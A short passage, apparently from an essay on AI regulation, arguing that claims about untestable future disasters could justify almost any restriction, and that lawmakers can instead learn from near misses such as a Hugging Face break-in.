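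That is a good argument for preparing early, but it could justify almost any restriction, since nobody can test a claim about a disaster that has never happened. Lawmakers can learn from near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in, before a disaster happens.
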